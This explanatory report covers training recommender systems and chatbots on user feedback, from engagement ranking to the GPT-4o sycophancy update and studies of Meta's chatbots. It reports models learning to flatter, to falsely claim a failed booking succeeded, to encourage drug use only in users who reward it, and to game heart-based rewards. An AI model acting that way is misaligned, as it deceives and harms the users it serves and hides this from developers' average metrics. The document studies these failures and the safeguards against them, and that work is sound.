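Social media companies use similar signals to rank posts. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), TikTok reportedly predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. In April 2023, Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and spending at least two minutes on it. Platforms rank posts this way because most of their revenue comes from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025)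 explains, so they earn more when people stay longer and see more ads.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about every post, in random order.

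Posts selected by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological selection (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24). Readers also said the engagement-ranked posts made them feel worse about the other side (0.17). They slightly preferred the engagement-ranked posts overall (0.06), but for political posts they preferred the chronological selection (0.18).

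In Twitter's own randomized tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. For political posts, then, the ranking that increased time spent was not the one whose posts people said they wanted more, though the differences in what they wanted were fairly small.

The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the same people judged both sets of posts, so the study is good evidence of what the ranking selected and how people reacted to each post. It did not test the effects of using one feed or the other for months. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds and found no significant effect on political polarization after two weeks to three months.

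The researchers also ranked the posts by what people said they wanted, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility. But most of the reduction came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore show them fewer opposing views. However, the researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included civil posts from the other side that people were happy to see.

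A more recent two-month experiment compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and one that reduced the influence of extreme users and made toxic posts less likely to appear (Northwestern University, 2026). The researchers analyzed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform about as much. This suggests that platforms can change what they rank for without making their product less pleasant, at least over two months.

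Some platforms now try to reward what happens after the click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system for Pinterest that gives an item credit for what the user does later in the session, with less credit the later an action comes. It also subtracts credit when someone opens an item and quickly leaves, with a cutoff that depends on the type of user. Netflix's system, described in *GenRec* (2026), gives more weight to the kinds of viewing that were associated in past data with coming back or exploring more of the catalog. Long-term results are too noisy and slow to use directly, so Netflix estimates them from earlier behavior.

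A misleading thumbnail should be less effective in these systems than in one that rewards clicks. But they still measure what people do on the platform, which doesn't show whether someone who returns every night is glad to or wishes they could stop.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single replies as a reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

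OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. A simple example shows how this can happen without anyone changing the main signal. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' thumbs would give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the developer multiplies the thumbs score by a weight *w* and adds it, the totals are

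honest: 0.8 + 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.7 + 0.9*w*

The honest answer scores higher overall as long as *w* is below 0.2. Above that, training favors the flattering answer, even though the main signal still scores the honest one higher.

The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked good separately may together have made the model more sycophantic. No one has published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs reward, so this case can't show how much the thumbs data contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

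OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so it went ahead. Its user trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are mostly immediate reactions. A model that has learned to please people in the moment should do well in such trials, so they were poorly suited to catching this problem.

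In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve people's well-being, says more broadly that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and have trouble turning them into dense training signals. It cites a report of a user whose late-night chat grew into days of continuous conversation. The chatbot's replies, each of which could have earned a thumbs-up, kept reinforcing a sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating got worse.

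### Manipulating the most susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown that this could go much further. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Their method can learn from single replies marked good or bad, without comparisons between two answers. They repeated the cycle of conversations, ratings and training several times.

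In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk people out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Its advice was almost entirely appropriate at first, but it learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

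Realistically, not everyone would reward such encouragement, so the researchers also trained the therapy chatbot with only 2 percent of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A made-up example shows why training produces this strategy and why it may not show up in average ratings. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible, and they approve of good advice 30 percent of the time and harmful advice 90 percent of the time. Other users approve of good advice 80 percent of the time and harmful advice 10 percent of the time.

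| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 79.0% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 11.6% |
| Harmful advice only for susceptible users | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 80.2% |

The targeted strategy gets the highest approval, so training favors it. But a developer who checked only the average would see a gain of about one point, which looks like an ordinary improvement.

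Common safeguards worked only partly. Adding standard safety training data, even as 75 percent of the mix, reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model replaced its lies with subtler attempts to discourage people from booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change even in the most harmful models.

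The simulated users behaved as the researchers had instructed, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, but it does show that a small number could be enough for a chatbot to learn to give it. Targeting those people also requires some clue about who is susceptible, which a chatbot can get from the conversation or its memory of earlier ones. Using paid annotators usually reduces this risk, because the model has no information about who will rate its answer and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

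### Ratings after the consequences are known

A chatbot can earn a good rating at the end of a conversation by giving good advice, or by leading the user to expect a better result than they will get. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the second option by asking for the rating later. In their main example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution but can't see the products' features, so they have to ask a chatbot acting as a shop assistant. With immediate feedback, the customer rates the conversation before finding out whether the television they bought meets this requirement, and with hindsight feedback they rate it afterwards.

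Letting real customers act on bad advice to collect training data would take too long and could harm people. Instead, a larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. The simulated outcome depends on the product's actual features, not on what the chatbot said about them, so exaggerating no longer helps. MONA keeps later outcomes from influencing the overseer's rating, whereas this method reveals an outcome that the chatbot's claims can't change.

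As training on immediate feedback went on, simulated customers gave higher ratings but made worse purchases. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training with hindsight improved both the ratings and the purchases. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

They then tested the two finished shop assistants on 200 people, assigning each person to one at random. They scored each decision 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable purchase scored the lowest available price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

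| Result with real people | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the decision, people were about equally satisfied with both versions. A company that compared only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either, even though one version led people to decisions that were on average worse than buying nothing.

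This is the strongest experimental evidence here that the timing of a rating can matter. In both conditions the feedback was a judgment of the whole conversation, so the experiment doesn't test density. A whole-output judgment can therefore have the same weakness as a thumbs-up on one reply if people give it before they know what happened. Hindsight is also unusually easy in the shopping task, because one fact settles whether a product is suitable. For advice about a career or a marriage, a simulation would have to cover years, and its mistakes would matter much more.

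### What immediate reactions can tell developers

Immediate reactions can still be useful. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether new users' first-day reactions to Meta's AI chatbot were related to whether they still used it in the second week. A 10-point increase in a user's rate of heart reactions went with 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot. The same increase went with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who were enthusiastic from the start may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

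Han and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict hearts. They tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly to earn hearts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates of hearts in live tests. Before releasing a new version, Meta could therefore use the reward model to predict whether users would react better or worse to it.

The reward model was less reliable as a target. When the researchers gave it too much influence, the chatbot learned to end its replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave hearts when they say goodbye. People gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, mostly in certain kinds of conversation. A 28 percent increase from that rate is only about three more hearts per 10,000 replies, but training to achieve it made the chatbot's tone noticeably more cheerful.

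Meta's researchers found further problems while developing social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question. A model trained on those reactions favored long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question had made the good answer possible. Rating every reply doesn't solve this credit assignment problem, because people withhold credit from a useful step until they see the result.

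Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanked them or wished them good night. They may have been rating the whole conversation, as the peak-end rule would suggest, but the rating was recorded for the farewell. Reward models could also score well by recognizing the type of conversation, because some types, such as romantic role-play, had very different shares of positive reactions from others.

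Some of these problems come from misreading the reaction, so better interpretation might help. A person who stops reading an AI-written summary above their search results may have found the answer or given up. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (November 2026) trains a model to infer satisfaction from such behavior. The method removes one piece of behavior at a time and checks how much the predicted satisfaction changes. It then rewards the model for correctly interpreting the pieces that change the prediction most, as well as for predicting satisfaction. This could correct a misleading signal, but it can't help when a user is satisfied with a wrong answer.

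### Limiting the signal and checking other outcomes

The simplest safeguard is to give reactions less weight. Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights for predicted hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3). They assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with a weight of 0.1 got 9.7 percent more hearts than the version with none, and the version with 0.3 got 28 percent more. Both scored lower on safety in offline tests. Helpfulness hardly fell with the lower weight but fell more with the higher one. A small weight therefore limited these losses but did not prevent them, and the right weight would probably differ for another model or signal.

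Nie and colleagues went further and stopped using reactions as a direct reward. Their main signal came from trained annotators who compared replies. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help choose the best of several replies for the next round of training. The model could still pick up bad habits from the chosen replies, but it had less opportunity to find replies that exploited the predictions.

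They also learned to distrust very high scores. For their twelfth version, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7 percent of the time on users' prompts, but only 43.7 percent on prompts from internal testing. In a live test, active users used the chatbot 2.9 percent less, though the researchers had been trying to increase use. They now aim for a win rate of about 60 percent and treat anything above 65 percent, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning. These limits are based mainly on one failure, so they are more a rule of thumb than a tested threshold.

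The live test was useful because it measured an outcome that the reward model didn't directly predict. To notice when a signal has stopped working, developers need outcomes that they measure but don't train on. The choice of outcome also matters. Seven of the eight versions Meta released to the public increased engagement over their seven-day tests, with the amount of use rising by as much as 19.4 percent, but this doesn't show that people were better off for using the chatbots more.

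After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good. This would have given more weight to the testers who thought something was off. Developers could check advice more directly by asking a sample of users several weeks later whether they had followed it and how it had turned out. Some users wouldn't reply, and others wouldn't know whether the advice had made the difference. Developers would also have to keep the answers out of training, or they would need another measure to check this one.
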